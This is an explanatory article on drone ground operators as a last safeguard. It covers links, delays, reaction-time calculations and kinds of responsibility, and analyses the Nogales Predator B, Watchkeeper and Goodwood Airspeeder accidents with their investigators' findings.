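# Ground operators as the last safeguard for drone missions, and who is responsible when intervention fails

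## How a ground operator supervises a drone and can intervene

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Software does much of the flying, while a ground operator watches the mission on a screen and can send commands by radio. An intervention is a command that corrects or stops what the drone is doing. Designers, mechanics and planners do their work before take-off, so when a motor fails over a street, the ground operator is often the last person who can change the outcome.

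The word "operator" is confusing because aviation law uses "UAS operator" (unmanned aircraft system operator) for the company, agency or armed force that runs the flights. It calls the ground operator who is responsible for the safety of a flight the "remote pilot". After an accident, the two can bear quite different responsibilities.

Drones have crashed more often than crewed aircraft. In 2015, the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 Reaper drones to accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Alan Hobbs's chapter on the human side of drone flying. Those figures are old and come from one air force. Hobbs attributes the general gap partly to uncertified parts and missing backup systems, and partly to designers who gave too little thought to the people at the controls.

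### The control station and its radio link

The control station for a small drone may be a hand-held controller with a screen. The station for a large drone looks more like an office or an industrial control room, with several monitors, a keyboard and a trackball, and room for technicians and a camera operator beside the remote pilot. The displays typically show the drone's position on a map, its planned route, height, speed, fuel or battery charge, the strength of the radio link, any warnings and the picture from an onboard camera.

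A pilot in a cockpit hears the engine, feels turbulence and smells smoke. The ground operator gets none of this and may have only a narrow camera view. Hobbs cites a remote pilot who apparently did not know, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down. Many control stations use text or numbers for information that a cockpit instrument would show at a glance. One pilot told Hobbs's research team that crews sometimes wrote the numbers down to see how they were changing. Simple actions can also be slow. On NASA's Ikhana drone, highlighting the aircraft on an air traffic controller's radar took seven steps through menus, compared with one step in a cockpit.

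Everything the ground operator sees and sends passes over the command-and-control (C2) link. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025) describes a typical link as a radio connection to a mobile mast or satellite, followed by a network and often the public internet. Short-range radio in the shared bands is cheap but has little protection against interference. The 4G network covers most of the UK, but only up to roughly 120 metres above the ground, and it exposes the link to attack over the internet. Satellites reach remote places, but heavy rain can weaken some of the broadband services. An attacker can also jam or imitate the radio signal.

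Even a working link adds delay. According to Hobbs, a command sent from a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, and the reply can take just as long. A round trip by satellite can take a second or more. A hobbyist sees a model aircraft respond directly and waits only for the outgoing signal, whereas a ground operator at a screen must also wait for the reply. Steering by hand through a one-second delay is hard, and a drone that depended on constant steering could not survive a break in the link. Nearly all the aircraft Hobbs discusses therefore stabilise themselves to some degree, and the remote pilot supervises. Take-off and landing have moved in this direction too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that student Reaper crews now train to do both by satellite, work that used to fall to a separate crew.

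### Commands and automatic safeguards

The mildest intervention is to change the drone's course, height or speed. A hold command makes a multirotor (a drone with several rotors) hover and a fixed-wing drone circle. "Return" sends the drone back to a preset point, and "land" brings it down at a suitable place. These commands work only if the drone can still fly or glide. Flight termination ends the flight to limit harm, for example by cutting power.

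European guidance sorts these responses by the severity of the situation. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued for flights that need a risk assessment, reserves contingency procedures for abnormal flights that put nobody in immediate danger and emergency procedures for loss of control. The UK counterpart, the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, counts any use of the flight termination system as loss of control, even when the drone is inside the permitted area and the ground operator ends the flight at the right moment.

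Because nobody is on board, deliberately destroying the drone can be the right decision. Hobbs warns that a pilot's habit of trying to save the aircraft may not suit cases where other people are at risk. But drones can also be destroyed by mistake. The first loss of a Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, happened when a flight-termination message was sent in error. Hobbs and a colleague recommend that the termination command require two separate and dissimilar actions, which guards against accidental activation but takes slightly longer in a real emergency.

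Several safeguards work without waiting for the ground operator. A geofence is a programmed boundary that triggers a response, such as stopping or turning back, when the drone crosses it. A parachute can open on a signal from an onboard sensor as well as on command. Some drones also start emergency procedures themselves. In *The unseen hand*, Margo Marchbank's article on drone automation, a manager at Textron Systems says an engine failure can trigger steps such as cutting electrical load and heading for base, which leaves the ground operator free to think.

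When the radio link breaks, the drone at first carries on with its last command while an onboard timer runs, because most missions would be unworkable if every brief dropout sent the aircraft home. If that command was a temporary turn towards high ground, the drone can keep heading that way during the wait. When the timer expires, the drone starts its programmed lost-link routine, which might be to climb to regain the signal or fly to a set position. Once the link returns, the remote pilot has to check that any control settings changed during the gap won't make the aircraft lurch.

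How well the lost-link routine works depends on its settings. One pilot in Hobbs's account, tired of a drone that kept turning for home, set the timer just short of the length of the whole mission. Another crew forgot to update the route as the flight went on, so a lost link would have sent the aircraft through terrain until the next crew spotted the error at handover.

A frozen workstation can leave a ground operator connected to a drone but unable to control it, and the operator may then need to intervene by cutting the link. Marchbank describes a Global Hawk whose ground workstation locked up in August 2021, after 14 hours in the air. The aircraft had a programmed return to base for such a failure, but the remote pilot did not cut the link, and it arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. US Air Force investigators concluded that it would have made a normal approach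 if the link had been cut.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation define the human's role by its relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop watches the machine act and can override it, and a human out of the loop cannot intervene.

Mitchell Bannink, chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, told Marchbank that civil drones were still mostly at the in-the-loop stage. Hobbs uses "in the loop" only for manual control, and so treats most remote pilots as supervisors already. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an action. Someone who approves a route and then watches the autopilot fly it is in the loop for the route and on the loop for each turn. The operator's role can also change during a flight, since a lost link puts the operator out of the loop until the connection returns.

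UK law treats only the last of these positions as an "autonomous operation". The Law Commission (2024), which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that the term means an operation in which the remote pilot is not able to intervene. In practice, a person with a working link and a termination button may still have no time to use them.

### Five steps against the clock

For avoiding other aircraft, EASA divides the task into detecting, deciding, commanding, executing and a feedback loop. For faults in general it helps to split the deciding in two, because people can see an alarm and misread it. A successful intervention then has five steps:

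1. Notice the fault. One pilot in Hobbs's account had a stuck throttle and realised it only when the aircraft was 300 feet above the height it should have held.
2. Understand it. Another told a drone to circle and saw it turn the wrong way. That might be a fault, a wrong setting or the software doing something the pilot had not expected, and each calls for a different remedy.
3. Choose a response. Landing, ditching, opening a parachute and terminating the flight put different people at risk, and the ground below may have to be checked first.
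4. Send the command. A pilot hurrying to lower the landing gear shut down the engine, because the two controls were side by side.
5. Have the aircraft obey. The signal has to arrive, and then the drone needs time to stop, turn or open its parachute.

Each step takes time, and all of it has to fit before the harm:

*notice + understand + choose + send + obey < time before harm*

Even the correct command fails if it reaches the drone too late. The time available starts running when the fault begins, which may be well before any alarm sounds. Downlink delay means the ground operator notices the fault later, and uplink delay means the command takes longer to arrive. A command that arrives in time may still fail because the operator chose badly.

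An operating organisation can allow time for intervention by surrounding the planned flight area with a safety margin. EASA's method for calculating this margin normally assumes that a person takes one second to react. For a multirotor flying at 10 metres per second, the example margin is 22.1 metres: 7 for errors in position and mapping, 10 for travel during that second, and about 5 for braking. A fixed-wing drone at 30 metres per second needs 195.9 metres, mostly because it has to turn around, and a further second of satellite delay would add 30 metres. EASA allows a shorter reaction time for an automatic geofence.

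The time available to intervene differs for other hazards. The draft standard Hobbs describes for keeping drones clear of other aircraft uses a time of roughly 35 seconds before the closest approach. An operator has far less time when a multirotor loses all thrust.

Without air resistance, a drone that loses all thrust while hovering at 120 metres, the usual height limit for small drones in Europe, would hit the ground after 4.9 seconds at about 175 kilometres an hour. The time to fall a height *h* is √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, so the time here is √(240/9.81). Drag would lengthen the fall somewhat. The operator cannot make the drone hold its position, return or land under power, so the only useful command is to deploy the parachute.

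Suppose the satellite link has half a second of delay each way and the parachute takes 1.5 seconds to open (an assumed figure; real systems vary). The table compares an operator who reacts in one second, EASA's figure, with one who needs three seconds to notice the problem, understand it and choose a response.

| Event | One-second reaction | Three-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Motors stop | 0 s, at 120 m | 0 s, at 120 m |
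| Failure appears on the screen | 0.5 s, at 119 m | 0.5 s, at 119 m |
| Ground operator sends the command | 1.5 s, at 109 m | 3.5 s, at 60 m |
| Command reaches the drone | 2.0 s, at 100 m | 4.0 s, at 42 m |
| Parachute is open | 3.5 s, at 60 m | Too late: impact at 4.9 s |

One second is a fair allowance for somebody who sees a drone cross a line and already knows what to do. It is optimistic for an unexpected failure, especially after hours in which nothing has happened (see the section on the limits of human attention). A faster link is of limited help. With a nearby antenna and a round trip of 0.2 seconds, the slower ground operator's parachute would open about 12 metres up, a quarter of a second before impact. If an onboard sensor fired the parachute within half a second, it would open at about 100 metres. A fall from 30 metres lasts only 2.5 seconds, so even the quick ground operator,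 who needs 3.5 seconds in all, is too late.

### Kinds of responsibility

When an intervention fails, the question "who was responsible?" can mean several things, and the answer may differ for each. The last two rows of the table are about the grounds on which someone has to pay.

| Kind | Meaning | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | A person, act or event helped to bring the harm about. | A cracked propeller makes a drone fall on a cyclist. |
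| Moral responsibility | A person deserves blame, given what he or she knew and could have done. | A ground operator sees a low-battery warning and keeps filming over a crowd. |
| Regulatory responsibility | A person or organisation must answer to the regulator for a duty under aviation rules. | An operating organisation skips required maintenance and the regulator suspends its authorisation. |
| Civil responsibility | A person or organisation must compensate the victim. | The injured cyclist claims lost wages from the operating organisation. |
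| Criminal responsibility | The state may punish a person or organisation for an offence. | A court convicts a remote pilot of recklessly endangering an airliner. |
| Fault-based liability | The victim must prove carelessness or other wrongdoing to be paid. | The cyclist proves that the ground operator ignored the drone's wind limit. |
| Strict liability | The victim is owed payment without proof of fault. | The cyclist proves that the drone caused the injury, and a hidden defect is no defence. |

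A ground operator who presses the right button a second too late may be one cause of an accident without deserving blame. Permission to fly doesn't settle who pays either, since EASA's risk assessment expressly excludes liability and insurance. Under the same guidance, the operating organisation is responsible for safe operation and one remote pilot is in charge of the safe conduct of each flight, so a regulator may question both.

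## Interventions that caused the crash: a Predator B in 2006 and a Watchkeeper in 2018

A ground operator can act too late to save a failing drone, but can also send a wrong command that crashes a drone still able to fly. Wrong commands crashed a border-patrol Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006 and a British Army Watchkeeper at Aberporth, Wales, in 2018.

### The Nogales flight and its two consoles

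US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the Nogales aircraft, a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan and the same MQ-9 designation as the Air Force's Reaper. CBP was the operating organisation, but the manufacturer, General Atomics, employed the pilot and flew and maintained the drone under contract. The crash led to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) first investigation of a drone accident, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Cites Wide Range of Safety Issues in First Investigation*.

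The flight was due to leave Libby Army Airfield at 17:00 on 24 April but took off at 18:51 because one of the two control consoles could not connect to the aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), a technician restarted the equipment without success and then phoned General Atomics, whose support staff had not seen the problem before. They recommended swapping the main processor cards between the consoles, and both consoles connected after the swap.

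The consoles looked almost identical. A pilot normally flew the aircraft from the first while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the second, which changed the function of that console's condition lever.

| Lever position | While the console controls the camera | While the console controls the aircraft |
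|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the camera's iris | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run |
| Middle | Locks the iris | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine |
| Back | Closes the iris | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow, to cut drag |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so somebody had to push it forward before a transfer or the engine would stop. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and told the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before the transfer. But CBP's procedures put the technician in the second seat to help with the checklist.

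The pilot that night held a commercial licence and an instructor's certificate. He had flown the Predator B for 27 hours and the older Predator A, whose console had no condition lever, for 519 hours.

The pilot took over for his second turn of the night at 03:00. The first console's lower screen soon went blank, and when the picture returned the data had frozen. He phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. The Border Patrol agent left the second console and walked out of the control station. The technician advised the pilot to change consoles, and the pilot did so without using the checklist or matching the lever positions on the two consoles. He later told investigators he had been in a hurry.

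Recordings and air traffic logs give the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console. |
| 03:32:58 | The lever there is in the stop position. |
| 03:33:01 | A lower screen displays an engine-out warning. |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears. |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down. |
| 03:34:11 | The drone starts a left turn. |
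| 03:35:03 | All data and video from the drone stop. |
| 03:39:45 | An air traffic controller loses the drone's transponder code and radios the pilot. |
| 03:40 | The pilot reports a lost link. |
| About 03:50 | The drone hits the ground. |

The Predator B came down on a rocky slope about 10 nautical miles north-west of Nogales airport. The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) puts the site within 100 yards of a house. The crash injured nobody.

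### A stopped engine that looked like a frozen screen

The pilot noticed the drone was losing height but did not know why. On the first console, engine readings normally appeared over the flight picture and turned red when they fell too low. The second console did not usually display them, because the camera operator did not need them. The engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen, among several highlighted warnings that were not ranked. The audible alarm used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and assumed the satellite connection had dropped.

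According to the technician, the pilot then said that the second console had frozen too. The recorded data later showed that it was working. Still, the pilot's suspicion was reasonable, because both consoles had frozen before, the system gave no message when one froze, and the second console now contained a processor card from the console that had failed to connect before take-off.

"Mode confusion" is the human-factors term for acting as though a system were in one mode when it is in another. The Nogales lever made this mistake easy because it changed from a camera control to a fuel control at the moment of transfer without moving or looking any different.

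The crew based their second intervention on the misdiagnosis. The technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the drone would start its lost-link routine. The pilot said he had made this decision, and the technician said he had advised it. In that routine, a Predator B below its preset height would turn to a preset heading and climb at full power for 51 seconds, then follow a programmed route until somebody restored the link. It could not land by itself, so if the link never came back, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

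All of this depended on a running engine. With the engine off, the drone began to fly the lost-link route but kept sinking and soon dropped out of the ground antenna's line of sight. Attempts to reconnect failed.

According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The aircraft could restart it automatically when the lever was in the forward range, but nobody moved the lever in time. The instructor reached the control station shortly after the technician had cut the transmitter, looked at the controls and said that they were in the wrong positions. By then the drone had switched off its backup satellite connection to save battery power, and the automatic ignition did not work without that connection.

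At Nogales, cutting the link removed the crew's remaining means of restarting the engine. The same command would have saved the Global Hawk whose workstation froze in August 2021. The crew therefore needed to know whether they had a frozen console or a stopped engine before they cut the link.

The power loss also shut off the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height, so controllers could no longer see the drone's height as it sank through 14,000 feet, the floor of its reserved airspace. They expected it to fly its usual lost-link course at 15,000 feet. The pilot told them about the lost link but not about the descent, and neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency.

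Two interventions failed, at different steps of the five described earlier. Changing consoles was a sound choice, but it failed at the sending step because the transfer included an unintended fuel cut-off. Cutting the link failed at the understanding step. Reaction time was much less of a problem than in the parachute example, because data kept arriving for two minutes after the engine-out warning and the drone stayed in the air for about 15 minutes.

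### How the NTSB divided the causes

The board concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the lack of a flight instructor in the control station. It listed the unresolved console freezes, inadequate maintenance by General Atomics and inadequate supervision by CBP as contributing factors.

The instructor's absence was an organisational failure as well as a personal one. Normally an Air Force representative reviewed a pilot's training records before CBP approved the pilot. General Atomics asked CBP to add this pilot to its approved list before that review was complete. A CBP employee who was still training to do these reviews agreed verbally, on condition that an instructor was physically present whenever the pilot flew. The pilot had not completed five items on his training form, including the handover of control in the air. His records list no specific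 training in switching consoles, and he had no Predator B simulator to practise on.

The NTSB counted 16 freezes in the control station's log from 12 December 2005 onwards. In its letter to CBP, it listed nine in the three months before the crash, including two on the day of take-off. The freezes had become routine, and staff restarted the system and carried on without tracing the cause. Investigators tried to reproduce the freezes in May 2006 but could not. The NTSB also criticised the swapping of processor cards to clear the drone for flight, because this might only have moved the fault to the backup console.

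Nobody outside CBP was well placed to catch these problems. The drone flew as a government aircraft, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had only limited authority over it and CBP had to regulate itself. But CBP's staff lacked the engineering and maintenance expertise to judge General Atomics' work. CBP could not certify the drone as airworthy, and the FAA temporarily waived that requirement, partly for national security reasons. The NTSB acknowledged that CBP had been ordered to start flying within a very short time.

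Even the lost-link route had weaknesses. To check that its waypoints avoided populated areas, CBP and a contractor had relied on a website with satellite images, some up to three years old. The pilot who set up the mission had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, well below the reserved airspace, so the drone might have left that airspace even with its engine running.

The board did not mention the lever or the warnings in its statement of probable cause, although it criticised both at length in its letter. It addressed them in the first two of its 22 recommendations, 17 of which were for CBP and five for the FAA. It first asked CBP to make General Atomics modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine inadvertently, and then asked for distinct warnings, ranked by urgency.

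Several other recommendations addressed the failed recovery. The board wanted a way to restart the engine without line-of-sight radio, a transponder that kept working after an engine failure, and lost-link routes that avoided endangering people on the ground and led to a safe crash area if the link was not restored. It also asked CBP to find the cause of the freezes, train pilots until they were proficient in emergencies, and have a backup pilot readily available. Its recommendations to the FAA included requiring operators to report safety incidents within 30 days.

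A design change that had already been proposed would have blocked any transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. The board could not evaluate it because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details.

Neither the accident brief nor the letter mentions a fine, a dismissal or a prosecution. The NTSB's job is to find causes and recommend changes. The only recorded consequence for the pilot came on 5 May 2006, when the Air Force representative refused to approve him to fly the MQ-9 because he had not completed some training modules, gaps that had been in his file before the crash.

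### Watchkeeper WK050: an engine cut during an automatic climb

The Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone, supplied by the defence company Thales, with an automatic landing system. On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper numbered WK050 was coming in to land at West Wales Airport. According to Forces News' summary of the official findings, *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, the drone touched down beyond its planned point, and the computer did not register that it had landed. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the system abandoned the landing and began a go-around, powering up the engine and climbing away so that it could make another approach.

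The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres above the ground. The drone glided across a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing point. Firefighters cleaned up spilt fuel, and nobody was hurt, according to Aviation Safety Network's user-written entry *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018).

The aircraft would probably have recovered if the crew had not intervened. Forces News reports the finding that it "would have completed its automatic go-around", after which the crew could have commanded another approach. As printed, the article's sentence applies this to the case where the crew had "taken control", but a "not" seems to be missing, since the pilot did intervene and the drone crashed.

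The aircraft received the command and carried it out, but Forces News does not explain what the crew could see or why the pilot cut the engine, so it is uncertain which earlier step failed. The pilot may have believed that the drone was still rolling towards the end of the runway. Stopping the engine would then have been a sensible response to out-of-date information, and the failure would have been in understanding the situation. Or the pilot may have known that the drone was climbing but distrusted the climb, in which case the failure would have been in choosing the response.

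The article also does not divide blame among the crew, their training, the interface and the Army, and it mentions no sanction. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the inquiry report under freedom of information law, with redactions to protect personal data, relations with allies and a contractor's technical details. The ministry told Forces News it had already acted on problems in the reports, and Thales said it had dealt with most of the recommendations.

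Army crews had reason to distrust the landing system. When another Watchkeeper, WK031, came in to land in turbulence in 2014, its computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air. The software pushed the nose down, as it would after a real landing, and the drone dived into the ground. FlightGlobal reports that the system indicated a landing, and that the crew learned of the crash from a "crash" call on the tower's radio frequency. They then tried to cut the engine, with no effect.

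WK031's computer registered a landing before the aircraft had touched down, while WK050's failed to detect that the aircraft had landed. A stricter test for touchdown helps prevent false detections but makes missed landings more likely. This trade-off is a general difficulty in designing such systems, and it may or may not have contributed to the 2018 crash.

In a third crash, in November 2015, the crew again intervened just before impact. WK006 had twice failed to land at Boscombe Down when its two-man crew selected "master override". The onboard systems then drove it into the runway with its nose 35 degrees down, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), which emphasizes the software.

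Two more Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017. Janes reports that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how the aircraft works and for giving its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity". Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* says that investigators blamed the second crash on a computer failure and found that inadequate training had contributed. These cases make it more plausible that a design or training problem lay behind the WK050 intervention, but we cannot tell from them what its pilot was thinking.

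### Testing the "pilot error" explanation

FlightGlobal began an early report on the Nogales crash with the words "Operator error caused", using "operator" to mean the person at the console. Similar wording was still in use in 2021, when CHIRP's *Drones Feedback*, a newsletter from a confidential UK incident-reporting programme, ran a headline attributing the $6 million loss of a military Reaper to "pilot error".

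There is a serious case for holding the pilot responsible for the 2006 Predator B crash at Nogales. The checklist was at the console, and following it would have kept the engine running. The drone's automatic height, speed and heading controls were on, so it would probably have flown steadily while he read. He did not ask the technician to take the second seat, and he skipped many of the required steps for alerting air traffic control. The NTSB concluded that he was not proficient in emergency procedures.

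But another crew had already made much the same mistake. In July 2004, the crew of a Coast Guard Altair, a drone very similar to the Predator B, switched operating positions and cut off the fuel, stopping the engine. When different people make the same mistake with similar equipment, the equipment becomes a likely cause. The design did not make a crash inevitable, though, because the Altair crew managed to restart their engine. The NTSB also does not say how many crews changed consoles without trouble, and without that number nobody can calculate how often crews made this mistake with the lever.

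The pilot's omission was a cause of the Nogales crash, but "pilot error" is a poor explanation of it. Forgetting to move one lever should not be enough to stop an engine in flight, and a simple block on mismatched levers would have made the mistake harmless. The lack of supervision is also part of the explanation. The instructor spotted the problem as soon as he saw the controls, and he might have spotted it while the link was still working if CBP and General Atomics had enforced the condition that he be present. Blaming the pilot alone would ignore both organisations' role, a pattern that Madeleine Elish describes with the term "moral crumple zone" (see the section on the Tempe prosecution).

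The evidence on WK050 supports only the conclusion that the pilot's command turned a recoverable landing into a crash after the computer had failed to register the touchdown. How much of the crash can be blamed on pilot error depends on whether the display misled the pilot.

Small drones can have the same weakness. In June 2020 a pilot flying for an emergency service in Crawley, England, saw an unfamiliar icon on his controller. While trying to clear it, he activated the emergency cut-out, which stopped the motors, and the drone fell about 70 feet into a pond. He had six hours' flying experience, according to *Aeryon SkyRanger R60* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The two separate, dissimilar actions that Hobbs and a colleague recommend for flight termination are meant to prevent this kind of accident.

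A ban on human override would probably have saved WK050, but it would also have barred the intervention that saved a Tekever AR5 drone in December 2020. Both of the drone's engines shut down unexpectedly as it circled before landing at Lydd, in Kent. The AAIB reports that a pilot on the ground took control and landed it safely, and that the likely cause of the shutdown was a data error on board. The pilot could see the drone directly and did not have to work out from a console what it was doing.

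## Commands that could not save the flight: Goodwood 2019 and West Bridgford 2026

The Tekever pilot at Lydd could save his drone because it still responded to his commands. In two other British accidents, the people on the ground acted correctly and the drone crashed anyway. At Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex in 2019, a large demonstrator drone flew away after its kill switch, which was meant to stop the motors in flight, had no effect. In West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, in 2026, a police drone went out of control nine seconds after the first warning, while its pilot was already bringing it back.

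### The Goodwood fly-away

The Airspeeder Mk II was an electric drone with four rotors that weighed 95 kilograms and was three metres long. It was a three-quarter-scale version of a racing aircraft that would carry a person. The Australian company Alauda designed, built and operated it with a staff of a chief executive, one permanent employee and several part-time students, according to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021).

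On 4 July 2019 the company flew the drone for about 200 guests, most of them on a roof terrace overlooking the runway. About 35,000 people were at a public event roughly a nautical mile away. Just over a minute after take-off, the drone levelled off in a turn without any command from the remote pilot. He immediately told the maintenance controller beside him, who tried to trigger the kill switch from a laptop. This had no effect, and the drone began to climb. The remote pilot told the guests to take cover, and aerodrome staff warned air traffic control.

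The drone climbed for 4 minutes and 12 seconds, initially at about 2,000 feet a minute. A video analyst estimated its peak height at 7,867 feet, give or take 750 feet. By then it had entered controlled airspace at a holding point for airliners bound for Gatwick. When the battery ran down, the drone tipped over and fell into a wheat field on the edge of Chichester, 875 metres from its take-off point and 40 metres from occupied houses.

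Nobody was hurt, which the AAIB attributed to providence. The wind was light, and a stronger one might have carried the drone over the city. The drone hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy. European rules for low-risk flights set a limit of 80 joules for drones flown intentionally over uninvolved people.

### Why the kill switch was a weak backup

The remote pilot flew the Airspeeder with a hand-held transmitter. If its signal failed, the onboard controller was designed to keep the last throttle setting and level the aircraft to give the pilot a chance to reconnect. At Goodwood the signal failed during a climbing turn, so the drone levelled itself and kept climbing. Alauda had told the CAA that without pilot input the drone would "lose altitude gradually and crash land". That was true only once the battery was flat, which could take eight minutes.

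The drone had no satellite positioning, so it could not use a geofence or return by itself. The kill switch was the only backup. It had its own battery and a different radio frequency from the flight controls. On command, it opened a relay (an electrically operated switch) that cut power to the flight controller. Without instructions from the controller, the motors would stop.

The AAIB concluded that a lost link caused the loss of control, probably through radio interference or a failure on board. It could not establish why the kill switch also failed. The relay and a power lead had come off the switch's circuit board. The loss of either would have disabled the switch, but the crash may have torn them off. After investigators reattached them, the switch worked every time. Its board was a hobbyist's prototype with loose jumper wires. A specialist found that the electronics of both systems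 did not meet even the standard for non-critical equipment.

The two systems used separate batteries and frequencies, but the switch was only partly independent. Both circuit boards sat in the same box, exposed to the same vibration, and both systems depended on the same relay. The day before, Alauda's other Airspeeder had lost power and landed hard, and the company had moved that aircraft's control box into the remaining one without a detailed inspection. The hard landing could have weakened both boards.

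A simple calculation shows why shared causes matter so much. Suppose the flight link fails on one flight in 1,000, and the kill switch fails one time in 100 when somebody needs it. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 100,000. Now suppose that one link failure in ten comes from something that also disables the switch. Both then fail on about one flight in 9,200. Making the switch itself ten times more reliable would improve that only to about one in 9,900. (The figures are invented, since Alauda did not know the failure rates of its components.)

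The crew tested the kill switch before take-off and it worked, but they tested it on the ground and never across the area where the drone would fly. For their radio survey, they took the control box out of the aircraft, carried it around the boundary and measured only the flight-control signal. This did not show whether the kill command would reach the edge of the display area, or whether the aluminium frame would block it. The switch's radio link was one-way, so nobody could tell during the flight whether it was still connected.

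The relay was also wired to keep the power on unless the switch actively cut it, so a dead switch had no visible effect until an emergency. With the opposite wiring, a failed switch would have stopped the motors and dropped the drone. The AAIB thought this more acceptable than a fly-away, provided the drone was over an empty display area. It also thought that stopping the motors automatically as soon as the radio link was lost would be safer.

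Both changes would cause more unwanted shutdowns. A Department for Transport list of AAIB investigations includes the PW Orca, a drone that crashed in Warwickshire in March 2025 after an inadvertent shutdown in flight. The case for shutting a drone down when in doubt therefore depends on the ground below being empty.

A shut-off can work when the fault lies elsewhere in the aircraft. In the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* (2026), a faulty navigation module took a drone out of its geofenced area. The fault had not affected the termination system, so the people in charge of the flight were able to terminate it after confirming that the drone was over a safe area.

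### Two seconds to stop the motors

A working kill switch would still have needed a quick command. Once the motors stopped at a height of 20 metres, the drone would fall for 2.02 seconds and keep moving forward. The plan for the display included a 45-metre buffer zone, with the guests' viewing platform another 30 metres beyond it. If the drone was at the edge of the display area and heading straight for the guests, the time left to cut the power was:

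*time to act = distance available ÷ speed − 2.02 seconds*

The table gives the AAIB's results for two speeds and applies the same formula to the highest speed of the accident flight.

| Speed | Time to act if the drone is to land inside the buffer | Time to act if it is to land short of the guests |
|---|---|---|
| 11 metres per second (the CAA's limit) | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 16.7 metres per second (the display speed in Alauda's safety case) | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
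| 25 metres per second (the highest speed in the flight) | None | 1.0 s |

In that time the remote pilot had to recognise that he had lost control and tell his colleague, who then had to enter a command on the laptop. Alauda's written procedure was even slower. The pilot was to repeat "DARK" over the radio while spotters looked for people and ushered them away. He would then try to reconnect, walking closer if necessary, and only after that order the kill command. Alauda's calculation of how far the drone would travel included no reaction time.

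The remote pilot did not follow that slow sequence, and there is no sign that hesitation caused the fly-away. But even a perfectly reliable switch would have protected the guests only if the crew kept to the speed limit and reacted almost at once.

### What the regulator had checked

Alauda needed an exemption from the CAA because the drone weighed more than 20 kilograms. It applied on 9 May 2019 with a safety case, a set of documents describing the aircraft, the planned flights and the risks.

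CAA staff identified the main weaknesses from the documents. They discussed the reliance on a kill switch, and on 26 June they emailed Alauda to warn that the flight posed a high risk to the public and that critical recovery systems appeared to be missing. They also reduced the maximum height from 400 feet to 67, had the take-off point moved further from the guests and asked for more space between the drone and the audience.

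The CAA approved the flight without meeting Alauda or inspecting the aircraft. It also did not require wiring diagrams or photographs of the control systems, which could have revealed the prototype board. Alauda claimed that the drone had passed an airworthiness assessment by Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). When the CAA asked CASA about the company, CASA replied that it needed Alauda's permission to release anything, and the CAA relied on the information Alauda had supplied. CASA later told the AAIB that it had made no specific assessment of the aircraft.

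The safety case had obvious gaps. Alauda listed 22 hazards and rated 16 as potentially catastrophic, including a radio failure, but did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed too. It also proposed handling a fly-away with the return-to-home function, which the drone did not have. The CAA received the final version on 3 July and approved the flight the same day, without showing the revised documents to the airworthiness specialist who had raised concerns.

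Two CAA employees travelled to Goodwood the next day and asked to observe the pre-flight briefing. The crew declined because time was short, so the employees watched the flight with the guests. An inspection could have shown them that the drone lacked the height and battery monitoring the CAA had requested, and that there was only one kill switch, although Alauda had promised one for every spotter.

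The CAA's restrictions on height and area were sensible, but they relied on somebody being able to bring the drone down quickly, and nobody at the CAA had seen the device meant to do that. The CAA told investigators that it did not have the resources to follow up every exemption.

The AAIB made 15 safety recommendations, 13 of them to the CAA. Before authorising an unfamiliar drone, the CAA should physically examine it and watch a test flight. It should evaluate in detail any onboard system that an applicant relies on to reduce a serious risk, set minimum standards for safety systems, and ask for radio survey reports when those systems depend on a radio link. Guidance on safety areas should account for reaction times. Other recommendations covered flight recorders, hazardous batteries, safety management and the consequences of breaking the conditions of an authorisation.

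The AAIB also asked the CAA and EASA to adopt design and reliability standards for drones capable of an impact above 80 joules. Its remaining recommendation was that Alauda design, build and test its aircraft to appropriate standards. Before leaving Goodwood, CAA staff told the company that they would withdraw the exemption. In its coverage of the AAIB's findings, Aerospace Testing International reported that Alauda was building ten Mk3 Airspeeders for a series of uncrewed races.

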